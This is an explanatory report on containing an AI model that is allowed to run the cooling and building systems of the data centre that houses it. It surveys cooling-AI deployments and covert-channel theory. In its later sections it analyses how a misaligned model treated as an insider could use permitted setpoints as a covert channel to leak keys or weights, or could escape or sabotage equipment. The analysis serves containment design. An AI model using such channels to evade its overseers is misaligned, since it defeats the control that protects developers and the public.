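# Risks of giving contained AI systems control of their own facility infrastructure

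## Contained AI systems and the buildings that house them

Suppose a company keeps an advanced AI model on servers in one room of a data centre, with no wired or wireless connection to the internet. The company isolated the model because it does not yet know how the model will behave and expects that rivals and foreign governments would like a copy. The servers give off a lot of heat, which costs money to remove, and the model is good at problems of this kind, so the company asks it to run the cooling. To do this, the model needs temperature readings from around the room and a way to send commands to pumps, valves and chillers. The model still has no direct internet connection, but it is now connected to the building's systems, which may be connected to outside networks.

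The company's request is reasonable on engineering grounds. *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes the power drawn by one cabinet of servers climbing from about 120 kilowatts to several hundred, with megawatt cabinets expected soon. Liquid cooling is becoming standard because air alone stops being enough at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts a cabinet, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026). Patti Engineering, a firm that builds control systems, warns that cabinet temperatures can climb towards their limits within minutes of losing cooling. The software that schedules the computing jobs can also forecast fairly well where the next hour's heat will come from, which an ordinary thermostat cannot do.

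### What containment is for

Containment means limiting all the paths by which an AI system can affect or communicate with the world outside a set boundary. Much early thinking concerned how to test an AI that might be as capable as its testers. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, described the task as stopping such a system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, while keeping the testers' observations trustworthy. They said a container should block unintended inputs and outputs, protect the logs, support checks that can halt the system, make runs repeatable, allow a clean reset of the hardware afterwards, and stop parallel experiments from communicating with each other.

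*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) also grades containment measures by how much they reduce a system's usefulness. An off-button within easy reach has almost no effect, whereas restricting a system to a few multiple-choice answers is "heavy" containment because it makes the system much less useful. Operators would connect a contained system to its building in large part because a model that can do no useful work is expensive to keep. Because containment can limit usefulness, the paper treats it as a tool for testing and development rather than a means of lasting safety.

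The more recent *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) explicitly includes physical boundaries. It defines a sandbox as a controlled, instrumented environment for testing AI under bounded risk, and uses "residual risk" for whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls. In one example, the boundary around a warehouse robot on a test stand consists of a separated network and a guarded work area, and a safety relay trips if the robot's contact force exceeds the permitted range. An AI system that operates valves and pumps is more like that robot than like a chatbot.

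Containment guards against two threats, one from outside the facility and one from inside. The outside threat is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is. RAND, an American policy research institute, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that anyone who obtained the weights would have a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of such a theft as of December 2025, but the report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Containment against theft protects both the developer's property and the public, whom a thief could use the model to harm.

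The other threat is the model itself. It might copy itself to computers outside, interfere with tests of its behaviour, or sabotage the work or equipment around it. Containment against this threat protects everyone outside the boundary, as well as the developers' ability to trust what they observe. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for sites that must resist the most capable states, names both threats and classes the misbehaving model as a form of insider.

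The label "insider" fits the cooling case closely. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an insider in its glossary as an entity inside the security perimeter that has authority to use a system's resources but uses them in a way its authorisers did not approve. A thief has to find a way into the building's controls, whereas the company would have given the model in the data hall access to them and a good reason to use them every few minutes.

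### What an air gap does and does not separate

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and outside networks. Staff can still move data across one by copying files to a removable device and carrying it from one machine to the other, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes. The term refers only to networks, so an air-gapped hall still draws electricity and releases heat, and people still walk in and out of it.

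Babcock and colleagues thought an air gap was not enough to contain an AI system. It reduces the number of channels through which information or influence can pass, but it does not preserve the integrity of the test data or the test hardware. They also expected air gaps to be hard to maintain, partly because developers make unintended connections when working around technical problems. A link giving the AI system control of the cooling plant would be deliberate, but people would make it for a similar reason, to get something working. Whether the link breaks the air gap depends on what the building's network connects to, which the people who built the air gap may not know.

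### How a building holds a temperature

Operational technology (OT) means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. It includes badge readers and room thermometers as well as the industrial control systems that run power stations and water plants. A building management system (BMS) is the OT that runs a building's cooling, ventilation and lighting, often with links to power, doors and alarms. NIST calls this a building automation system.

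Most BMS functions use four elements. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature or flow, and turns it into an electrical signal. A setpoint is the target value the system tries to hold. A controller is the device or program that compares the measurement with the setpoint and works out a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor, switch or circuit breaker, carries out the correction.

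If a sensor at the front of a cabinet in an air-cooled part of the hall measures 27 °C and the setpoint is 25 °C, the controller calculates an error of two degrees. In the simplest scheme, the correction is proportional to the error; many controllers also account for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. The controller then signals an actuator to open a valve further, which lets more chilled water into the air handler, a large fan unit that blows air across cold pipes. The air leaves cooler, and the water carries the extra heat to the chiller.

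The chiller is a refrigeration machine with its own sensor and setpoint for the temperature of the water it sends out. As more heat arrives, its controller runs the compressor harder to keep that water cold. The cold water returns to the hall, the air at the cabinet cools, and some time later the first sensor reads 26 °C. The error has halved, so the valve closes partway, and the cycle repeats. In liquid cooling, a coolant distribution unit replaces the air handler and circulates fluid to the servers themselves, but the control logic is the same.

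In a closed loop, the result of each action feeds into the next. NIST notes that loops are often nested, with one supplying the setpoint for another, and that they repeat on cycles ranging from milliseconds to minutes. An AI system that runs the cooling would most naturally choose the setpoints for the existing loops, for example by having the chiller supply water at 18 °C instead of 16 °C, while the ordinary controllers keep moving the valves. It could also command the valves directly, which would give it finer control and leave fewer controllers between its commands and the equipment.

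Some arrangements only take measurements and leave people to act on them. In one of NIST's examples, a sensor detects high temperature in a server room and staff in a control centre switch on a spare air conditioner. The sensor is not wired to the air conditioner, but NIST still counts the whole arrangement, including the person, as operational technology. Similarly, facility integration is any connection through which an AI system reads from or acts on the building that houses it. A model that only receives temperatures and gives advice can still change how the chillers run if staff habitually follow its advice.

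Control engineers sort this equipment into layers using a scheme called the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, describe it in guidance on AI in operational technology, written with seven partner bodies. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, and level 1 the local controllers. Level 2 holds the systems that supervise a single process, including operators' screens, and level 3 those that supervise and keep records for a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to the guidance, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. A language model that set the temperature of its own chilled water would work on both sides of that division.

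### The rest of the building, and who looks after it

The building contains several systems besides cooling. The table shows how the work is usually divided at a large site, though contracts vary considerably.

| System | Main parts | Who usually installs it | Who usually maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Chillers, cooling towers, pumps, air handlers, coolant distribution units, leak detectors | Mechanical contractor, with a controls firm for the BMS | Facilities staff, with the makers' service engineers |
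| Power and batteries | Transformers, switchgear, backup batteries, generators and their fuel | Electrical contractor, with the equipment makers | Facilities electricians and the makers' service engineers |
| Fire detection and suppression | Smoke detectors, alarm panel, sprinklers or extinguishing gas | Specialist fire-protection contractor | The same kind of contractor, on an inspection schedule |
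| Doors | Badge readers, door controllers, locks, access server | Security systems firm | That firm, with the site's security team |
| Cameras | Cameras, recorders, guards' screens | Security systems firm | That firm, with the site's security team |
| Public address | Microphones, amplifiers, loudspeakers | Fire-alarm or audio contractor | The same contractor, or facilities staff |

Door locks work in much the same way as the cooling. A reader takes the data from a badge, a server checks it against a list of permissions, and a controller releases the lock or leaves it shut. NIST describes building automation systems in which temperature controls and badge readers share one installation. Fire systems tend to be more separate from other building controls. They are safety systems, which are meant to bring a dangerous situation to a safe state. In industrial plants, designers historically kept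 safety systems physically separate from the ordinary controls, although some modern products let the two communicate.

In newer data centres, building and computing systems are becoming less separate. *Data Centers* (2025), a trade article, lists building automation, power monitoring, data-centre management software, microgrid controllers and computing schedulers among the systems that now work on the same problems in different ways, and it calls for clear ownership of the control sequences. Siemens sells a suite that combines building management, power monitoring and other operational technology in a single view. Operators have good reasons to want this integration, but it may make it hard to let a contained AI system run the cooling without also giving it access to other systems.

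Responsibility for a data centre is divided among companies and teams even where its systems are connected. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that data-centre owners set the physical security requirements, while outside firms supply much of what is needed to meet them. One of these firms, Salute, provides guards and security technology from construction onwards and, according to one of its executives, serves 80% of data-centre operators worldwide. Where several companies rent space in one site, they also share responsibility for physical security. Automated Logic, a maker of building controls, describes friction between a facility's OT engineers and the corporate IT security team as one of the most persistent bottlenecks in construction. Facilities Dive reported that a 2026 framework for AI data centres from ASHRAE and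 two partners leaves facilities staff accountable for interpreting results, authorising actions and doing maintenance safely.

None of these groups has the job of containing an AI model. The team that does usually works on servers and networks, and much of the guidance it would use covers the same areas. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, covers only the computing environment and leaves the building and the operational technology (OT) behind its power and cooling to a later initiative. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training sites, and that physical and OT weaknesses matter more when the attacker is a state. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that attackers may tamper with cooling or power equipment before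 it reaches the site. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that "people aren't thinking about" cooling, fire suppression and access control.

### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

An AI system may run a building that it has no other connection to. For example, a model on a cloud provider's servers might adjust the ventilation of an office tower in another city, or predict when a pump in a waterworks will fail. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC mostly covers cases like these. The risks it describes include models that grow less accurate as the plant changes, false alarms that tire operators, and staff who lose the skill of running the equipment by hand. These are serious safety and reliability problems, but they have little to do with containment because nobody is trying to confine the model.

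An AI system may also run the building that houses it while keeping its ordinary network connections. Parts of this already exist as products. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) describes feeding circuit-level power draw, temperatures and the status of mechanical equipment from the building into the Nvidia software that schedules jobs and automates recovery on an AI cluster. This covers reading building data but not controlling the equipment, and conventional management software does the reading, not the AI model on the cluster. Google's cooling controller, the best-known case of AI acting on data-centre equipment, was not a contained system either. A model that runs its own hall has to remove the heat its computing produces, and a bad setpoint can stop its own servers. But a model with an internet connection would not need to use the chillers to reach the outside world.

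Control of a building can undermine containment only when the AI system is contained and the building is the one that houses it. The operators have then worked hard to remove the ordinary routes out, so any remaining route matters far more. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), for example, proposes sites that would protect trained models from the most advanced states through strict partitioning, hardware links that let data flow in only one direction, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these limits make the design unsuitable for general use. A model controlling a cooling loop at such a site would need to receive readings and send out setpoints, which a single one-way link cannot support.

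Giving a contained AI system control of its building also makes it harder to say where the system ends. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) defines an AI system as the software and the hardware it runs on, including whatever it uses to sense and act, such as cameras, screens and robot arms. By that definition, the thermometers, valves and chillers become part of the AI system once the company connects them. The company can extend the containment boundary to include the cooling plant, the network behind it and the contractors who service both, or it can keep the boundary at the wall of the data hall and accept that a working part of the system lies outside.

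## How much control AI systems have been given over data centres

Where a company should draw the containment boundary depends largely on how much it lets the AI system do in the building. Facility integration has four degrees. At the first, the system can only read data, such as temperatures, power draw and alarms. At the second, it advises a person, who decides what to do and does it. At the third, it acts with approval, preparing commands for a person to accept or reject. At the fourth, it acts directly, sending commands to the equipment without waiting for approval.

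An AI system that only reads facility data need not send any information out, so operators could deliver the readings through a one-way link. The model would still learn about its surroundings, which matters if the operators wanted to keep it ignorant of them. A system that also gives advice can influence things outside the containment boundary through the person who receives it. People read slowly and can ignore what they read, which limits the model's influence, but the model can also persuade them.

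When a person only has to approve changes, they have less to do and less reason to think. A controller that proposes a change every five minutes requires 288 decisions a day, nearly all of them routine, and few people would study the last as closely as the first. When the AI system acts directly, no person is involved. The system then has a standing path to equipment across the boundary, and only other software or hardware can stop a command.

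*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, uses a similar scale. The upper end of its scale, however, separates autonomous control of low-risk settings, such as comfort temperatures, from autonomous control of high-risk actions, such as an emergency boiler shutdown. This division is sensible for safety but less useful for containment, because even a harmless setpoint change crosses the containment boundary.

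### Google's cooling systems, 2016 to 2018

Google's cooling controller moved up this scale between 2016 and 2018. The company had started applying machine learning to its data centres around 2014, and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, joined later. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) explains why fixed rules did poorly. The equipment, the way staff run it and the weather interact in complicated ways, nobody can write a rule for every situation, and a model tuned to one building may not suit another.

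The 2016 system made recommendations. Engineers trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints, to predict the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.20, for every 100 units of energy the computers use, the building uses another 20 for cooling, electrical losses and everything else. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would keep the data centre within its operating limits.

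In a test on a live data centre, cooling energy fell by 40%. The overhead, meaning the part of the PUE above 1, fell by 15%, which would lower a PUE of 1.20 to 1.17. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2018 critique that the claim lacked peer review and that others could not reproduce it.

Google's operators, who had served as the check on the system, then asked for more automation. They told the developers that the system had taught them useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google went straight from taking the system's advice to letting it act directly, without a stage at which staff approved commands the system had prepared.

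Every five minutes, the new system took a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors. Its neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software picked the combination predicted to use the least energy while satisfying a set of safety constraints. It sent those actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them and carried them out.

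Over nine months the improvement grew from about 12% to about 30%, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Google measured the 30% as energy used per unit of cooling compared with the historical baseline, which differs from how it measured the earlier 40%, so the lower figure does not show a decline. Google had also limited the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for greater reliability, and planned to widen the range later. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was surprised to see the system use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

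Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, which are easiest to follow in the order in which a command would meet them:

1. **Uncertainty estimation.** The AI system calculated its confidence in each possible action, of which there were billions, and discarded those with low confidence.
2. **Two-layer verification.** Software checked the chosen actions against constraints that the operators had defined. The local control system then checked them again against its own constraints.
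3. **Constant communication.** The cloud software and the physical plant stayed in contact, presumably so that a lost connection would show up quickly.
4. **Continuous monitoring.** Google watched for any breach of the safety constraints while the system was running.
5. **Automatic failover.** A breach sent the plant to a neutral state without waiting for a person.
6. **Smooth transfer.** The handover avoided sudden changes to the equipment.
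7. **Rules and heuristics as backup.** Conventional automation could take over the cooling whenever the AI system stopped.
8. **Human override.** Operators could leave AI control at any time, and their commands took precedence over the system's.

These are good protections against an optimiser that makes mistakes. Several would also hinder a system working against its operators, particularly the local check, which sits outside the AI system and does not depend on its judgement. The confidence estimate would offer little protection in that case, because the suspect system produces it. Setpoint limits also do not stop information from leaving the boundary, because the local check accepts any temperature in the permitted range, whatever the reason for choosing it. Constant communication, which Google uses as a safeguard, would be another channel that a containment team had to control.

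Google's system was a narrow optimiser, not a general agent. Its networks predicted physical quantities, and its software searched for settings that would save energy. It could not write a program or hold a conversation. Writers often describe it as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its actions, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case because no public primary source establishes this.

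The system also ran in the cloud and controlled buildings over a network, and nobody was trying to keep it from communicating with the outside. Google's experience is therefore evidence that software can run chillers safely and save energy, but it doesn't test whether a capable model would stay contained if given the same controls.

### Wider control for narrow systems

Later projects differed mainly in how much of the plant the software could control. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a model at one group of sites has directly set only the supply airflow since 2021, while the BMS still operates the equipment. During the pilot, supply fan energy use fell by 20% on average and water use by 4%. In 2024, Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres and planned to design it into new ones built for AI.

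Meta trained the model in a simulator that combined past conditions with conditions that had never occurred in the buildings. Meta (2022) had explained that trial and error on a working site was unattractive because one miscalculation could cause a loss of power.

A Chinese trial in 2024 gave software lower-level control, letting it set fan speeds and valve openings in a commercial data centre. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The software learned from the site's operating records, without a simulator. The operator first let it control four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, and eventually all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours, the researchers saw no breach of the temperature limits, and they reported energy savings of 14% to 21%.

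The saving was smaller than suggested by the percentage, which compares the electricity used by the air-cooling units with that used by the servers. The units originally drew only about 4% to 6% as much as the servers, and the saving was roughly 1% of the servers' consumption. The software also tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly wider, which may have shifted a little of the work to chillers that the measure excludes. Still, the software directly controlled equipment in a working data centre for months, and the operator widened its authority only after seeing results.

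The researchers also compared methods on a small test site with 22 servers, where mistakes were tolerable. Two of the more aggressive alternatives saved energy by letting the air get too warm, so energy savings alone don't show that a controller is better.

### AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Newer products use AI agents, which can work through a task in several steps and call on other software. They cover more than a cooling optimiser does, but suppliers often give them less direct authority. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) describes a deployment announced in October 2026 across the sites of Aligned, a data-centre company. The agents draw on building management, power monitoring and operating documents, look for early signs of faults and answer staff's questions in ordinary language. The system is read-only, so it can inform and advise but cannot change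 a setpoint.

Honeywell's Forge Cognition allows AI more control. According to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), customers can run its agents in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and the agents can coordinate actions across connected building systems. Operators choose the level of oversight and can override the agents at any time. The pilot sites include Nvidia's Voyager campus, a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and an American university. The announcement does not list any data centres among the pilot sites or specify which commands agents can issue without approval in each mode.

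Industrial plants are trying similar systems. Honeywell (2026) demonstrated agents at a Borouge International site in Abu Dhabi, calling the demonstration a live proof of concept for an autonomous control room. Its process-automation chief said the agents were "actively managing process abnormalities". In data centres, NTT Data and the air-conditioning maker Daikin planned a trial, starting in July 2026, of AI that predicts the thermal state of servers and adjusts cooling to match (Telecompaper, *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*).

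Some automation that resembles an AI agent follows fixed rules rather than a language model's decisions. NVIDIA (2026) describes software called Mission Control that links an AI cluster to the building's controls. When a sensor detects a coolant leak, the software can stop jobs, isolate servers and coordinate with the BMS over power circuits and valves. Staff configure the response in advance according to where the leak is and how many devices it affects. Anyone who later gave an AI agent access to Mission Control would not have to build the connection between the cluster and the building's power and water.

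Published research offers little support for letting language models run cooling plant unsupervised. Neubauer and colleagues examined 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Only four reached a pilot, and none reported sustained operation. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used simulation alone. No study gave a language model autonomous control over actions with direct safety consequences. A language model set temperatures in only one real office, for a total of about seven and a half weeks, and the researchers reported energy savings of 47.9%. Keeping an office comfortable leaves much more room for error than cooling a hall full of AI servers.

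Neubauer and colleagues recommend independent sensor checks, hard-coded fallback controllers and software that enforces fixed limits before anyone gives language models more authority. They found none of these in the prototypes. They acknowledge that published research trails engineering practice. Models have also improved quickly since many of the studies. Better models might choose better setpoints, but engineers would still need to build the missing safeguards into the system around the model.

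### What operators would allow

Data-centre operators are cautious too. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked operators which decisions they would let an AI system make, assuming it had been adequately trained on historical data. Uptime Institute is a company that certifies and studies data centres.

| Decision or task | Would allow, 2025 | Would allow, 2026 |
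|---|---:|---:|
| Analyse sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Write operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Control equipment, for example through setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Arrange staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Make configuration changes | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

The clearest pattern in the answers is that fewer respondents would let AI control equipment than analyse data. While 31% would let AI choose setpoints within predefined ranges, much like Google's arrangement, only 16% would allow automated changes to the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. These figures measure what respondents would permit, not what they have installed. The survey also did not specify a type of AI, so an operator thinking of a chatbot may have answered differently from one thinking of a cooling optimiser.

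Suppliers also report hesitation. Uptime Institute (2026) surveyed 458 vendors, service providers and engineering firms early in the year. Three in four said at least some customers were reluctant to deploy AI because they worried about data quality, and 38% of vendors neither offered AI features nor planned to. The public record may understate the use of AI, though. Donnellan and colleagues note that the few organisations with experience of specialised AI keep their results quiet for competitive reasons.

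### The case for connecting AI to the building

The benefits are real enough that operators of contained systems will want them. Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, and are projected to use 945 by 2030, according to International Energy Agency figures quoted in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026). Cooling takes between 7% and 30% of a data centre's energy. If operators could cut cooling energy by a fifth across all data centres, they would save roughly 13 to 57 terawatt-hours in 2030. That would reduce costs and emissions, and free power for computing at sites that cannot get more from the grid.

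A saving of a fifth is an optimistic assumption for the whole industry. Google's 2016 result remains the usual benchmark, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that companies' figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. An efficient new building has less waste to remove than an old one with badly tuned controls.

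Speed is another reason to connect the systems. AI training can make a site's power demand rise and fall abruptly, which Google Cloud's *Agile AI architectures* (2025) calls "spikiness". With the job scheduler's forecast, software can prepare the cooling before sensors detect any extra heat. In the Chinese trial, the learned controller saved more as server load rose and kept the air behind the servers at a more even temperature, but it adjusted the plant at intervals of minutes. Neubauer and colleagues found that language-model agents took seconds to minutes per cycle, so local controllers still have to make any decisions needed within about a second.

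Coordinating cooling with computing can reduce waste even without better forecasts. An older DatacenterDynamics commentary on AI risks gives the example of a building management system that turns up the cooling in one place while a separate computing system moves the work elsewhere, so that cooling rises there as well. A single system that monitored both could avoid this waste, but it would also put more of the building's controls in one place, which a containment team would want to avoid.

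Automation may also prevent some human mistakes, because a controller can monitor thousands of readings overnight and apply the same procedure each time. This is attractive when more than half of operators have trouble finding qualified staff. In a survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 52% of operators expected AI to improve efficiency and 51% to make staff more productive, but only 40% expected fewer human errors, down 11 percentage points in a year. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) warns that staff may lose skills they no longer practise.

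Operators of a contained AI system could get these benefits without connecting the model to the facility's controls. The savings at Google, at Meta and in the Chinese data centre all came from narrow software that could run on a separate machine, and the job scheduler could send that machine a forecast of the computing load. A general model might do better by combining sensor data with manuals, maintenance records and knowledge of its own work, but there is little evidence that the extra saving would be large. In the study of plant control that Neubauer and colleagues considered closest to real operation, the language-model system beat an expert baseline by 1.9%, and even that study used a simulation.

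## What isolation means for a system that can sense and act on its surroundings

A model's isolation depends on every channel, meaning any path by which information or influence can pass from one place to another. If operators connect a contained model to its building, they cannot tell how isolated it still is by checking the network cables. A model that sets the temperature of the chilled water affects a machine outside its room, and a model that reads a thermometer learns something about its surroundings, whatever kind of link carries the data. Much of the theory dates from the 1970s to the 1990s, when computer scientists studied how to stop ordinary programs from leaking secrets on shared machines.

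### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program. The program needs the customer's confidential data to do its job, and the customer wants to be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. Access controls do not solve this, because the program has permission to read the data. A leak would also be hard to notice because, unlike a wrong answer, it usually leaves no evidence.

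Lampson listed ways for the data to escape. The program could save it in a file that the owner can open, or send the owner a message. It could hide data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive. Restricting the form of the bill would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer), but eliminating it would take much more. The program could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can detect the changes in speed. Such a channel is noisy and may be very slow, but it can carry information reliably as long as there is any effect to detect.

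A program could be confined by forbidding it to call any other program. Lampson called this rule total isolation and thought it quite impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. The more workable rules in his paper apply fairly well to buildings. Under "transitivity", if a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, the customer must confine that program too. So if a model sends setpoints to a building management system, the model's operators must either trust that system not to pass anything on or confine it along with the model. They must do the same for anything connected to that system.

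Under "masking", the customer determines everything that the program puts into a channel. For example, if the customer can calculate the bill in advance from published prices, the program cannot vary the bill to send information. Masking is hard to apply to an AI system that controls a facility. Operators could have separate software calculate every setpoint and reject any other value, but then they would not need the model's answer. Any skill the model adds would appear in the part of a setpoint that nobody can predict, and that part could also carry a message.

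Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a covert channel takes too many resources, the customer can limit how much information the channel carries and accept some leakage.

Decades later, Yampolskiy (2011) defined an AI version of the problem in *Leakproofing the singularity* and proposed a protocol for safer confinement. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had observed that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the remark. A system that let nothing out would be pointless because nobody could use or even study it.

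*On Controllability of AI* also discusses a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. This proof can make containment look harder than it is. It does not rule out confining a particular program, and it has little bearing on methods such as limiting a channel, which work without anyone predicting what the program will do.

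A bigger change since 1973 is that the confined system itself may now be able to plan a leak. In Lampson's setting, a human author had to plan the leak and write it into the program. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends the setting from specified programs to learnt agents that act strategically. Such an agent might find channels that its developers never thought of, so a list of known channels gives less assurance than it used to.

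### Overt, covert and side channels

An overt channel is one designed to carry information, such as the link a BMS uses to send alarms to an engineer's phone. A covert channel is one that someone can deliberately use to carry information, although it wasn't designed for that. If two neighbours agree that a raised blind means "come over", the blind becomes a covert channel. A side channel reveals information without anyone intending it. For example, when staff at a finance ministry work late during a crisis, the lit windows may reveal the crisis to passers-by.

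Covert channels and side channels can use the same physical effect, but only a covert channel involves an intent to send information. A data centre's electricity meter may show that a large computing job has started, which is a side channel. If a model changed its workload to signal to a person reading the meter, the meter would be part of a covert channel. The readings might look much the same in both cases.

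Setpoints are harder to classify. The link that carries them is an overt channel for temperatures, but someone could use it to send other information. NIST's glossary describes a *covert channel* as one that lets two cooperating parties pass information against the system's security policy without exceeding their access rights. A model that chose permitted setpoints to convey a message would fit this description. NIST's *covert storage channel* fits even better, because it involves one party writing to a location that another later reads, and a setpoint is a stored number. Lampson would probably have grouped the setpoint with the bill, as a legitimate channel that a program can misuse.

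Whether a flow counts as a leak also depends on the policy. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) compares a policy that forbids two programs to communicate with one that lets messages pass in a single direction. A path that is covert under the first policy may be an authorised route under the second. Operators therefore have to decide what to keep apart before they look for leaks. They can then check which way each facility integration carries information, how much it can carry, and who or what is at the other end.

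### Which way the information flows

Covert channels can threaten secrecy, by letting protected information out, or integrity, by letting untrusted information in. Gligor illustrated the integrity problem with an accounts program that prints cheques. Someone without the proper authority finds a hidden way to send instructions to this trusted program. They use it to make the company pay people it should not, even though no secret has leaked.

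A contained AI system in a building raises problems of both integrity and secrecy. Operators want to keep an untrusted model's output from reaching the chillers, which is an integrity problem. Protecting the outside world is largely a matter of secrecy, because the model's weights and messages must not leave.

| Aim | Flow from building to AI | Flow from AI to building |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the building from the AI | Allowed | Blocked |
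| Protect the world from the AI | Allowed | Blocked |
| Let the AI monitor the cooling | Needed | Not needed |
| Let the AI control the cooling | Needed | Needed |

Monitoring is compatible with both protective aims, but control requires the model to send output across its boundary, which both aims block. Better wiring cannot remove this conflict, because a setpoint has to leave the model's boundary to move a valve. If operators want the model to control the cooling, they have to let some output through and decide how much to allow and what happens to it on the other side.

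Data flowing into the system also carries risk. Thiergart and colleagues require operators to screen all external data for content meant to manipulate a model, but acknowledge that nobody can yet detect such content robustly. Temperature readings leave much less room for manipulation than documents do. Maintenance notes and alarm messages leave more room than temperature readings because people write them in ordinary language.

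One-way flows are also harder to build than they look. Computer systems often confirm that data has arrived, and *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) showed how the confirmation opens a path back. In its payroll example, a program holding protected data reports to a less protected program when it has finished, and it can convey information by choosing when to report. A filter that immediately sends a blank reply would close this path, but the sender would then have no confirmation that its message arrived, and the payroll may use the wrong hours. Losing an occasional room temperature reading matters much less, since another soon follows. Data from building sensors therefore suits the one-way links that RAND proposes for its secure sites.

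### How much it can carry

Suppose a model may write one setpoint every five minutes, choosing among 100 permitted values. Each choice can carry at most about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). With 288 writes a day, the setpoint can carry at most about 1,900 bits a day, or roughly 240 characters of plain text, however the model encodes them. This limit assumes that commands go out on a fixed schedule. If the model could choose when to send them, it could convey more. A model that also had to keep the hall cool could use only part of this capacity.

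A thousand such setpoints could carry about 240 kilobytes a day. According to IAPS, a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. A single terabyte would take about 11,000 years to leave at 240 kilobytes a day. The table compares this with an encryption key of 256 bits, a common size for a short, valuable secret.

| Permitted commands | Most it can carry in a day | Shortest time for one terabyte | Shortest time for a 256-bit key |
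|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One setpoint, 100 values, every five minutes | 1,900 bits | 11 million years | About 3 hours |
| A thousand setpoints, 100 values, every five minutes | 240 kilobytes | 11,000 years | One round of writes |
| One setpoint, five values, every hour | 56 bits | 390 million years | About 5 days |
| A thousand setpoints, five values, every hour | 7 kilobytes | 390,000 years | One round of writes |

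Developers already use the size of the weights as a defence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A thief who moved the weights quickly would stand out, and the company hopes eventually to set the limits low enough that it is very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. Thiergart and colleagues go further in their draft and call for a physical limit on outbound data.

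Passwords, keys and brief instructions to an accomplice are too short for their size to protect them. *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* (Carrara and Adams, 2016) distinguishes between systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information escapes and systems that fail only if information escapes continuously at a high enough rate. An AI data centre is both, since it holds terabytes of weights as well as secrets that would fit on a slip of paper.

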